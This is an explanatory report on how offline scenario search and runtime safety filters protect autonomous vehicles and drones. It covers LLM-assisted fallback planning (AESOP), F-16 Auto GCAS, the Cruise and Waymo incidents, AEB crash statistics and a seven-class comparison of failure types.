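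If the only fallback is full braking at rate b, and the car holds its speed v while it waits, the gap d has to satisfy

d ≥ vK + v²/(2b)

This is the same distance a car with a slow filter needs to stop. But here the car calculates this distance before deciding to wait, and brakes at once if the gap is too short. It can also slow down while it waits, which shortens the gap it needs.

| Longest check | Gap needed, holding 14 m/s | Gap needed, braking at 3 m/s² while waiting | Highest steady speed for a 20 m gap |
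|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 21 m | 17.8 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 35 m | 24.1 m | 9.3 m/s (33 km/h) |
| 4.3 s | 74.2 m | 32.6 m | 4.3 m/s (16 km/h) |

Slowing down delays the car needlessly whenever the object turns out to be a bag. After 1.5 s of gentle braking, the car has slowed to 9.5 m/s, and after 4.3 s it has almost stopped.

A car with several fallbacks has to keep all of them possible. Suppose the object is 40 m ahead and there is a lay-by 30 m ahead, which the car can enter at 5 m/s or less. If the car holds its speed for 1.5 s, it can still stop before the object, but it is too close to the lay-by to slow down for it. If it brakes at 3 m/s² instead, it can still either enter the lay-by or stop before the object.

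*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* calls this approach proactive. The planner prepares a branch for each way the situation might develop. All branches begin with the same stretch, so the car doesn't have to commit to one until more information is available. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until it has identified the problem, then switches to a fallback.

### A fast alarm and a slow answer

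*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a check by a language model. Its system, AESOP, is meant for dangers that depend on the meaning of a scene. For example, a delivery drone may be able to land on a roof but shouldn't if the roof is on fire.

AESOP works in five steps:

1. An object detector turns each camera image into a short text, and a small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
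2. A fast detector compares this embedding with stored ones from normal operation. If even the closest are too different, it raises an alarm.
3. The alarm starts a query to a large language model, which decides whether the robot can carry on or which fallback it should take.
4. While the query runs, the robot follows a plan that keeps open every fallback it had when the alarm went off.
5. When the answer arrives, the robot resumes its task or completes the chosen fallback.

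The planner makes the fourth step possible. At every time step, it calculates a normal plan and a recovery plan for each fallback. Each recovery plan must respect the robot's limits and end in its own recovery region, such as another landing site, within a planning horizon of T steps. The normal plan has to start with the same action as the recovery plans, so taking that action never closes them off. The recovery plans also have to agree with one another for K steps, the longest time the language model may take:

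uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all fallbacks i and j and all steps k up to K

Here uᵢ(k) is the action that recovery plan i prescribes at step k. After an alarm, the planner shortens both K and T by one at every step, so the robot can't keep postponing the decision. In practice, the robot usually slows down.

### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find such plans at the start, three things follow:

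- The robot always stays within its limits.
- At least one fallback is available at every moment.
- If the language model chooses a fallback, the robot is in the matching recovery region T + 1 steps after the alarm and stays there.

The proof is by induction over time steps. After the robot takes the first action of a recovery plan, the rest of the plan is still available. The robot can extend it by one action because the recovery regions are control invariant, meaning that from any state in a region, some action keeps the robot inside it. For example, a drone that has landed can stay landed.

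Before an alarm, this argument guarantees only that one fallback stays available. The planner requires recovery plans to agree for the next K steps, but once the robot takes one of those steps, two such plans agree for only K − 1, so the planner may have to drop one of them. After an alarm, the required number of steps also falls by one with each step taken, so every fallback available at the alarm stays available until the answer arrives.

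The theorem assumes that the regions are control-invariant, the start is feasible, the large language model answers within K steps, and the robot moves exactly as its dynamics model predicts. It also assumes fixed limits, so it doesn't cover a new obstacle that blocks a recovery plan. It doesn't cover the two judgements made by language models either. If the large model chooses a region that is on fire, the robot will still reach it.

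### Tests on simulated and real drones

The main test was 500 simulated drone flights. An anomaly appeared at a random time, and the planner gave the language model 1.5 s to choose a landing area. Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other planners.

| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen area |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans, but ignores the delay | 23% |
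| AESOP | 100% |

The second planner comes from the earlier paper *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. It always had some recovery plan, but it kept the drone flying as normal while the language model ran. By the time the model answered, the drone often could no longer reach the chosen area. The comparison is good evidence that planning for this delay matters. AESOP's 100% is what the theorem predicts, and it measures only whether the drone reached the chosen area, not whether the choice was right.

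On a real drone, the fast detector needed about 0.05 s per image. The large model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ran on a remote server and took 3.1 s on average over 500 trial queries. The researchers set K to 4.3 s, long enough for 95% of those queries. The system worked as intended in a handful of scenarios. When another drone was sitting on the landing box, the test drone backed away and landed on a second box. When the only unusual object was a keyboard on the floor, the test drone slowed down, waited for the large model's answer and then landed as planned.

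If a bound covers 95% of queries, about one answer in 20 arrives too late, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. Sinha and colleagues saw no late answers in their flights, but at that rate ten answers would all arrive in time in about 60% of cases. A default action for late answers would help, since at least one fallback is still available after K steps, but Sinha and colleagues leave this to future work.

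The time limit also restricts which model the robot can use. When asked to reason step by step about written air taxi scenarios, GPT-4 correctly decided whether an unusual scene called for a fallback 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 77%. But GPT-4 took almost 19 s per answer on the drone task, longer than the drone's 10 s planning horizon. The example car would travel about 264 m while waiting for such an answer. Both models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off between accuracy and delay.

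### Doing the slow reasoning beforehand

Later work aims to do most of the slow reasoning before any alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, which runs vision-language models offline or at a low frequency to turn general strategies, such as landing somewhere safe, into physical goals. Other models reason about what could go wrong, and FORTRESS uses their outputs to recognize dangerous areas quickly. When an alarm comes, the planner only has to find a path that avoids those areas and reaches one of the goals.

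This shortens the wait, but the safety of the path depends on which failures the models identified in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, explains that FORTRESS accepts a new fallback if it isn't close to a known failure state. It could therefore accept a fallback that leads to a failure nobody has listed.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* finds that in 2026 researchers across the field usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on experiments for unfamiliar situations and those that depend on the meaning of a scene. AESOP combines a proof that the robot can reach a fallback with tests of how well language models choose one.

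### A recovery recalculated throughout the flight

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) uses a fallback that its designers chose in advance, a roll and pull-up, so it doesn't lose time working out what to do. In flight, it only has to determine when to start the manoeuvre, so it keeps recalculating the manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page that gives the higher count, also states that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both percentages are right, the system can prevent about 74% of F-16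 fatalities.

The saves are stronger evidence than the 98%. The system waits until the last moment, so an activation is a fairly reliable sign that a crash was close, which isn't true of a filter that intervenes early. Calculating the filter's coverage would also require the number of aircraft that hit the ground despite having the system, which the AFRL page doesn't report.

There is less public evidence on unwanted activations. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights "without a single failure". That is about 16 per flight, so the test crews presumably provoked most of them. If real emergencies resemble the tests, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.2% per recovery. The result doesn't show how often the system intervenes when a pilot has the situation under control, and neither AFRL nor Air Combat Command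 gives that number alongside its figures on saves and tests.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a car's fallback. The ground doesn't move, and the air above an aircraft is usually empty, so pulling up is nearly always safer than continuing toward the ground. On a street, the safest fallback depends on who is nearby, and it can change within a second.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

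Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's response. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both firms' reports.

| Time from impact | Events |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it |
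| −0.25 s | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car while it is pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The software detects wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
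| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

In its statement on the reports, Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable. But according to Koopman's reading of Exponent's report, Exponent found that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented it. By the stopping-distance formula, a car braking at 7 m/s² had about 0.2 s to start braking, and the Cruise car took about 0.5 s to send the braking command.

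The fallback caused the second part of her injuries. According to Cruise, the software would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the collision correctly. Instead, it classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) if the slipping wheel hadn't triggered a stop.

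Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, names the collision detection subsystem as the faulty component. Cruise told NHTSA that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

Cruise had an interest in how the investigators presented these events. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Exponent's report is partly redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The facts that matter most here, the misclassified collision and the second movement, are more credible because they reflect badly on Cruise.

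### The information a fallback needs

Once the car had stopped, it could have waited for a slow check. A stationary car needs no braking distance, so K could have been seconds or even minutes. The software gave up this option after 0.05 s. The remote staff connected about three seconds later, and their slightly delayed video showed the pedestrian being thrown onto the hood. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is justified, even if the car blocks traffic.

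The software had no reliable position for the pedestrian. It had last classified her correctly 0.3 s before the impact, and the car's body hid much of her from its lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify them as a person's. She had been just in front of the car when the software lost track of her, so the lack of a tracked pedestrian wasn't evidence that the road was clear.

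A filter like the one Or proposes allows an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the measurements. It would have blocked the pullover if it had included a person under the car among the possible states. Koopman similarly writes that a car should not move after a collision until the positions of all vulnerable road users are unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car.

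Cruise designed the pullover to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term that can obscure this requirement. Koopman points out that it only means a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest available, and the definition doesn't consider what happens on the way to that state, so the pullover was a good plan when judged only by where it ended.

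Staying still after a collision requires less information than moving, which makes it a better default while the car waits for help. But it can do harm if the car is on a level crossing, in fast traffic or on fire, and it also blocks the road. Cruise cars had previously become stranded in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged the company to make its cars move out of the way.

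Some machines cannot stop and wait. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft whose fallback is an orbit around the craft it is approaching. It can coast there without using its thrusters, which leaves plenty of time for a slow check. They warn that a tiny disturbance may push the spacecraft out of the safe orbit. It therefore needs a controller that brings it back.

### Silent alarms and missing ways out

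AESOP's slow check never starts if the fast detector misses the hazard. Sinha and colleagues tested several fast detectors on simulated drives with misleading objects, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The best one, based on the language model Mistral, detected 95% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes. MPNet, the smaller model that ran on the drone, detected only 69%.

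Both figures are for an object detector that makes no mistakes. With the real detector's output, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%, partly because the detector wasn't trained on simulated images.

The large model can then misclassify a real danger as harmless. In the air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognized 89% of the dangerous anomalies. If this figure and Mistral's 95% held for the same hazards, and the errors were independent, one model or the other would miss about 15 in 100 dangerous anomalies.

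Making the fast detector more sensitive catches more hazards but slows the robot more often. On routes missing from its stored examples, one detector that worked directly on images caught 99% of anomalies but also raised an alarm in 57% of ordinary scenes. A car with this detector would spend much of its time slowing down when there was no hazard.

An anomaly detector may also miss a familiar scene that is about to become dangerous. In San Francisco, the Cruise car was tracking a pedestrian on a crosswalk and another car driving toward her, both common sights. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car itself hit the pedestrian, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for that possibility.

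In other cases, no safe fallback exists by the time the hazard appears. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s, the car can't brake in time. AESOP's theorem doesn't apply because the limits have changed. The car has to prepare earlier by allowing for the possibility that someone might step out of the hidden space. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* models this as a "blocked" mode with a smaller safe set.

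With the smaller safe set, the car has to drive more slowly past every van, whether or not anyone is behind it. With a response time of 0.5 s, the car can stop for a pedestrian 10 m ahead if it drives at no more than 8.8 m/s (32 km/h). For a pedestrian 5 m ahead, the limit is 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), and for one 2 m ahead it is 2.8 m/s (10 km/h). Designers have to choose the shortest distance at which the car should be able to stop for a pedestrian.

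## Which classes of failure each method covers

A filter can fail to protect a pedestrian because she steps out too close to the car, or because low sun hides her from the camera. A faster filter may help in the first case but does nothing in the second. To know what a method covers, engineers therefore have to ask which step of the check fails.

Both methods need a requirement that describes the harm. A search also needs a simulator that contains the hazard. A filter needs sensors that detect the hazard, enough time to respond, and an action that can still prevent the failure without causing harm of its own. One of the seven classes of failure meets all these conditions, and each of the other six fails to meet one of them.

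### Hazards that are modelled, sensed and met in time

Suppose the vehicle in front of the example car brakes hard on a clear, dry day, and the car's controller brakes too gently. An offline search can find this flaw before deployment because the simulator includes vehicles that brake hard. On the road, a runtime filter can brake harder than the controller because the sensors track the vehicle in front continuously and there is room to stop.

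Search has found such flaws in industrial software. AV-Fuzzer, for example, found that Apollo braked too late when other cars cut in. But none of the search studies described earlier measured whether repairing the flaws reduced crashes on the road.

There is field evidence on filters because millions of cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB), the most widely deployed runtime override. AEB brakes when a collision with something ahead is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted enough. It overrides a human driver instead of an automated controller.

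The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA that the research organization MITRE operates. According to MITRE (2025), the study linked 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states to equipment data for cars from model years 2015 to 2023. A later PARTS study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), looked at crashes with injuries.

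IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), two research bodies funded by insurers, have made their own estimates. IIHS's estimate is in *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), and Axios reports HLDI's in *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

| Type of crash or claim | Difference with AEB | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear crashes | 49% fewer | MITRE |
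| Front-to-rear crashes, model years 2015–2017 | 46% fewer | MITRE |
| Front-to-rear crashes, model years 2021–2023 | 52% fewer | MITRE |
| Rear-end crashes with injuries | Up to 60% fewer | MITRE |
| Single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists | 9% fewer | MITRE |
| Pedestrian crashes | 27% fewer | IIHS |
| Pedestrian crashes at night on roads without streetlights | No difference | IIHS |
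| Insurance claims for property damage | 13% fewer | Axios |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works much better against rear-end crashes than against crashes with pedestrians. A car ahead is large, stays in the lane and is usually in view for several seconds, while a pedestrian may appear late and is harder to detect. The size of the effect for pedestrians is uncertain. The 9% estimate also covers cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, while the 27% estimate covers only pedestrians and comes from an earlier study. AEB reduces insurance claims less than it reduces rear-end crashes, probably because many claims are for accidents that braking for an obstacle ahead can't prevent, such as scraping the car against a gatepost.

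All these studies compare cars with and without AEB. If people who buy AEB also drive more carefully, part of the difference is due to the drivers. But careful driving alone is unlikely to explain an effect of about half in a dataset this large.

Engineers can't apply the 49% figure to a self-driving car, because AEB often compensates for human errors such as looking away from the road. A controller that tracks every vehicle ahead makes different errors, so AEB's coverage could be very different.

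### Hazards that appear inside the response time

As calculated earlier, a response time of 0.5 s makes the example car hit pedestrians who step out between 14 and 21 m ahead. Cutting the response time to 0.2 s would let the car stop in time for those who step out beyond 16.8 m.

A search can find these failures by varying when the pedestrian steps out, provided the simulator reproduces the car's delays. The OpenPilot simulation described earlier couldn't produce crashes caused by late messages. A search can also test thousands of combinations of van position, walking speed and car speed to find a safe speed for passing parked vans. The filter can then enforce that speed.

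The evidence for this class comes mostly from the well-established physics of stopping. The Tempe crash is a real case in which a system used up the time it had to brake. Crash statistics don't show how large the class is, because they don't separate pedestrians who appeared too late for the vehicle to stop from pedestrians the system failed to detect.

### Sensing errors shared by controller and filter

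Engineers add a filter so that two components have to fail before anyone gets hurt. In a common-cause failure, one event makes both fail.

Suppose low sun dazzles the camera in 1 of 100 encounters with a pedestrian. In low sun, the controller's detector misses 1 in 10 pedestrians, and otherwise it misses 1 in 10,000. Overall, it misses about 1 in 910. The filter has a second camera and its own detector, with the same error rates.

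If the two detectors made errors independently, both would miss the same pedestrian in about 1 of 830,000 encounters (1/910 × 1/910). But low sun affects both, so the calculation has to treat each condition separately:

P(both miss) = 0.01 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.99 × (0.0001 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, 83 times the first estimate, and nearly all of these misses happen in low sun. The result is still optimistic because it assumes that the two detectors err independently in low sun, when two cameras pointing the same way may well miss the same pedestrians.

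The next table compares this filter with three others.

| The filter's source of information | Both miss the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| The controller's own detections | 1 in 910 |
| A second camera, which low sun also dazzles | 1 in 10,000 |
| A lidar that misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in any light | 1 in 910,000 |
| The same lidar, on roads where heavy spray sometimes affects both sensors | 1 in 90,000 |

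A filter that reuses the controller's detections adds no protection against pedestrians the controller misses. A filter that uses the lidar adds a lot, because the lidar keeps working when glare blinds the camera, even though it misses ten times as many pedestrians as the camera in good light.

In the last row, spray occurs in 1 of 1,000 encounters and makes each sensor miss 1 in 10 pedestrians. This rare condition accounts for about 90% of the pedestrians that both sensors miss. Separate sensors reduce the number of shared causes of failure, but the remaining shared causes account for most of the pedestrians that both miss.

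The controller and filter can also share a map, a clock or training data. Wang and colleagues list shared data and shared representations as sources of such failures. In a hypothetical example from Or, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, including a 0.2 m margin. Something blocks the robot's view, so it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space, but an outdated map shows a free aisle. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle, and the low-level controller accepts the shortcut because it treats the same map as valid. In Or's terms, this is a silent failure, because the software keeps running normally and raises no alarm.

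A monitor can look for conditions that cause a detector to miss pedestrians. The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* learns readable rules from labelled driving images. Each rule links a combination of conditions, such as weather, type of street, time of day and image contrast, to how often the detector makes mistakes. In low sun, such a monitor could signal the car to slow down even if no component has detected a pedestrian. It works only for conditions that appear in its training data and that it can recognize in operation.

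In a 2022 IIHS study, automatic emergency braking (AEB) made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night. This looks like a common-cause failure in the field, because darkness makes pedestrians hard to see for both the driver and a camera. Newer systems may do better.

Search can find a shared sensing error if the simulator can produce it. Engineers can easily simulate a camera that detects nothing for a second, and the search will show what the car does next. It is much harder to determine in simulation which real scenes would cause this failure, so estimates of how often it happens have to come from recordings.

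### Harms that no written constraint expresses

A filter that checks only for collisions will pass an action that causes some other harm. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this in a simulator where the car had to pass required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a budget. They made the planner skip checkpoints, drive through restricted areas or waste the budget, none of which necessarily causes a collision.

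Each system drove 108 runs with the same faults.

| System | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs with a restricted-area violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex filter for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Collision-avoidance filter (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% |
| Look-ahead check of driving safety | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Check of mission rules in the current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
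| Look-ahead check of driving safety and mission rules | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The zeros result from the filters' design. The filters check the distance to other vehicles, the time to a collision and the distance to the road's edge, so they could not detect a skipped checkpoint.

Two of the checks include mission rules. The one that checks only the current state detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more missions than it did without a filter, because the alarms often came too late. The look-ahead check simulates the car's motion and the mission's progress several steps ahead. If a command would break a rule during those steps, the check replaces the command with a cautious fallback that follows the lane and slows down.

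This fallback is also the system's main weakness. It intervened in all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and in 24 of those runs the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Slowing down doesn't bring a car back to a checkpoint it has passed, so a fallback that can plan a new route would help more than better detection.

The result also held when a learned driving policy replaced the hand-written planner. The full check raised the share of completed missions from 28% to 75%, though each system had only 36 runs.

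In runs without faults, the check also refused between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These rates are rough, because the shares of completed missions in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per setting.

Tsai and Hariri wrote the mission rules and then injected faults that broke those rules. Their study is good evidence that a filter can enforce a written rule, but not that it can prevent harms nobody has thought of, which are the ones that remain in this class. Search has the same limit, since it can look for skipped checkpoints only after an engineer has made the checkpoints a requirement.

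### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Passing the bus endangers children even if none is crossing at that moment, so a requirement that only rules out collisions doesn't cover this failure.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

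Waymo explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

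The car therefore had some rule about stopping for school buses, but a second rule overrode it. According to the filing, the sensors for detecting and avoiding people stayed fully functional while the cars drove past. That lowers the risk of a collision, but a working collision check did not keep the cars from passing the buses.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the update |
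| 22 September 2025 | First event that Waymo attributes to the update |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 24 November 2025 | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin, Texas |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a stopped school bus |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

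The Austin school district had documented the 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). In its filing, Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the update and no collisions.

The November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times reports in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after the fix was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Having no citations is weaker evidence than having no incidents, because police can act only after somebody records and reports a violation.

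A search could have tested the August update against the requirement that the car stay stopped until the stop arm retracts. It would have found the fault only if the simulated buses and traffic triggered the new predictions. A filter could have enforced the same requirement on the road, whatever the controller calculated about blocking the bus, but it would have needed to recognize the lights and the stop arm reliably.

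### Conditions absent from the simulator

A search can't find a failure that depends on a condition missing from the simulator. A filter may still prevent that failure if the condition changes something the filter measures. The F-16's ground-collision system calculates the aircraft's path toward the terrain, so it works whether the pilot has fainted or become disoriented. Similarly, a filter that measures free distance will brake for a mattress on the road even if nobody simulated one.

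Water on the road is harder to cover because a flooded road may have no obstacle on it, so a filter that checks only free distance could let the car continue. According to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), a copy of a recall notice, Waymo's software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The recall affected up to 3,791 vehicles. Waymo changed the scope of its operations as an interim measure. When neither method covers a condition, keeping vehicles away from it is often the quickest protection.

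The notice doesn't show that Waymo's simulator lacked floods. The simulator may have included them while the requirement didn't cover driving into water. The car slowed down first, which suggests the software detected something unusual and had no adequate rule for it.

A filter also depends on its own model of how the vehicle moves. When the same engineers build the simulator and the filter, they may leave the same condition, such as ice, out of both, and the filter then gives no protection against the failures the search missed. Outside aviation, there is little evidence that filters cope with unmodelled conditions. Few researchers have compared simulated failures with real ones, so it is unknown how many failures such conditions cause.

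### Failures caused by the filter

A needless emergency stop does no harm on an empty road, but it can cause a collision if another car is close behind. A car might be following 15 m behind the example car at the same 14 m/s, with a driver who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the filter also brakes at 7 m/s² to a standstill, the following car hits the example car at 9.2 m/s (33 km/h). If the filter brakes at only 3 m/s², the following car avoids the collision with about 9 m to spare.

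In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software error could cause false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 newer Teslas, after 354 complaints. Those complaints involved cars using features such as adaptive cruise control, so the braking may have come from the controller rather than the emergency-braking filter.

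Complaints and recalls show that false braking happens, but not how often, because many drivers never report it. The field studies of AEB don't measure the rate either. Police records show which car hit which, but seldom whether the car in front had braked for no reason. It is therefore unclear how many crashes false braking causes for each crash AEB prevents.

A filter can also push a vehicle from one kind of failure into another. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, a car with the ORCA filter, which intervened about 50 times per run, broke the restricted-area rule in 41% of runs, compared with 31% without a filter. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the filter probably steered the car away from traffic without checking whether it was entering a restricted area.

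A search can find failures of this kind, but only if engineers run the filter in the simulation, include traffic behind the car and count a collision from behind as a failure. Designers can also make the filter intervene later or more gently, but intervening later, as with Uber's one-second wait, leaves less time to avoid real hazards, and intervening more gently leaves less braking.

### Failures no action can avoid

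When a collision is already inevitable, a filter can still reduce the injury by braking.

A search may return many such failures, like the crosswalk runs in which pedestrians walked into a stopped car. They are still useful if engineers look in each run for the last moment when a different action would have prevented the collision. When a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, that moment comes before the car reaches the van, while it can still slow down. There may be no such moment if a person walks into a stopped car.

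Companies have an interest in calling a crash unavoidable, and Cruise's claim that the first impact in San Francisco was unavoidable is disputed. Anyone making such a claim needs to state the starting time and the available actions they assume.

### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). She reported minor injuries.

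Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (quoted in Education Week, 2026). If so, braking removed about 88% of the car's kinetic energy.

It is hard to tell whether a faster response after she became visible could have prevented this failure, because Waymo didn't publish the response time in that statement. By the stopping-distance formula, a car braking at 7 m/s² from 6 mph needs another half metre to stop. Starting to brake 0.07 s earlier would have gained that half metre.

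The collision looks avoidable if we count from the moment the school and the queue came into view. At a constant deceleration, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225. With the same response time and braking, a car at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before the point of contact. This calculation relies on Waymo's figures and assumes that the girl would have been in the same place.

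The car was traveling at 17 mph and broke no speed limit. The limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. A filter can't check "appropriate caution" until somebody turns it into a number, so the crash also belongs among the harms that no written constraint expresses.

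Waymo says that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Even if that is right, a comparison with a human driver doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly.

### A school bus in Austin

The incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 happened after Waymo's fix. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also a preliminary report, the car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

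A filter that checks only for collisions has no constraint against this harm. For the controller, it is closer to a sensing error, since the car had stopped and was checking whether the signals were active. The human check then failed too. If the assistant had poor images from the car's own cameras, the two errors had a common cause, and better cameras might prevent both. If the images were clear and the assistant misread them, the errors were separate, and the fix would be training or asking a second person. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

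The car was stationary, so there was time for a second check. A stricter rule could keep it in place until both the software and the assistant had classified the signals as inactive. That would have prevented this incident, but the filter would then cause another failure by making some cars block traffic beside parked buses.

The boundaries between classes depend on when engineers start timing and whether they count a rule as written if another rule or a person's answer can override it. Recording every step that broke down is more useful than forcing each failure into one class, because each step needs a different repair. One failure can then count in several classes, so the class totals no longer add up to the number of failures.

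### The seven classes compared

| Class | What offline search can do | What a runtime filter can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Modelled, sensed and met in time | Find the flaw so that engineers can repair it | Prevent the failure | Strong for filters: 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes with AEB (MITRE). Searches find real flaws, but their effect on road crashes is unmeasured |
| 2. Appears inside the response time | Find the critical distances and a safer speed | Lower the speed at impact, or enforce the safer speed beforehand | Well-established physics and individual crashes |
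| 3. Sensing error shared by controller and filter | Find errors that the simulated sensors can produce | Little, unless it has separate sensors or recognizes bad conditions | No measurable effect of pedestrian AEB on unlit roads at night (IIHS) |
| 4. No written constraint expresses the harm | Nothing until someone writes a requirement | Nothing until someone writes a constraint | One simulated study (Tsai and Hariri) and the school bus incidents |
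| 5. Condition absent from the simulator | Nothing until someone adds the condition | Prevent the failure if the condition changes something it measures and its own model still holds | F-16 recoveries, but little evidence for cars |
| 6. Caused by the filter | Find it if the filter and surrounding traffic are in the simulation | Reduce it by intervening later or more gently, at a cost in protection | Recalls and complaints, without a reliable rate |
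| 7. No action can avoid it | Show whether an earlier choice would have prevented it | Reduce the injury | Well-established physics. Whether a real crash belongs here is often disputed |

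## Testing the controller and the filter together

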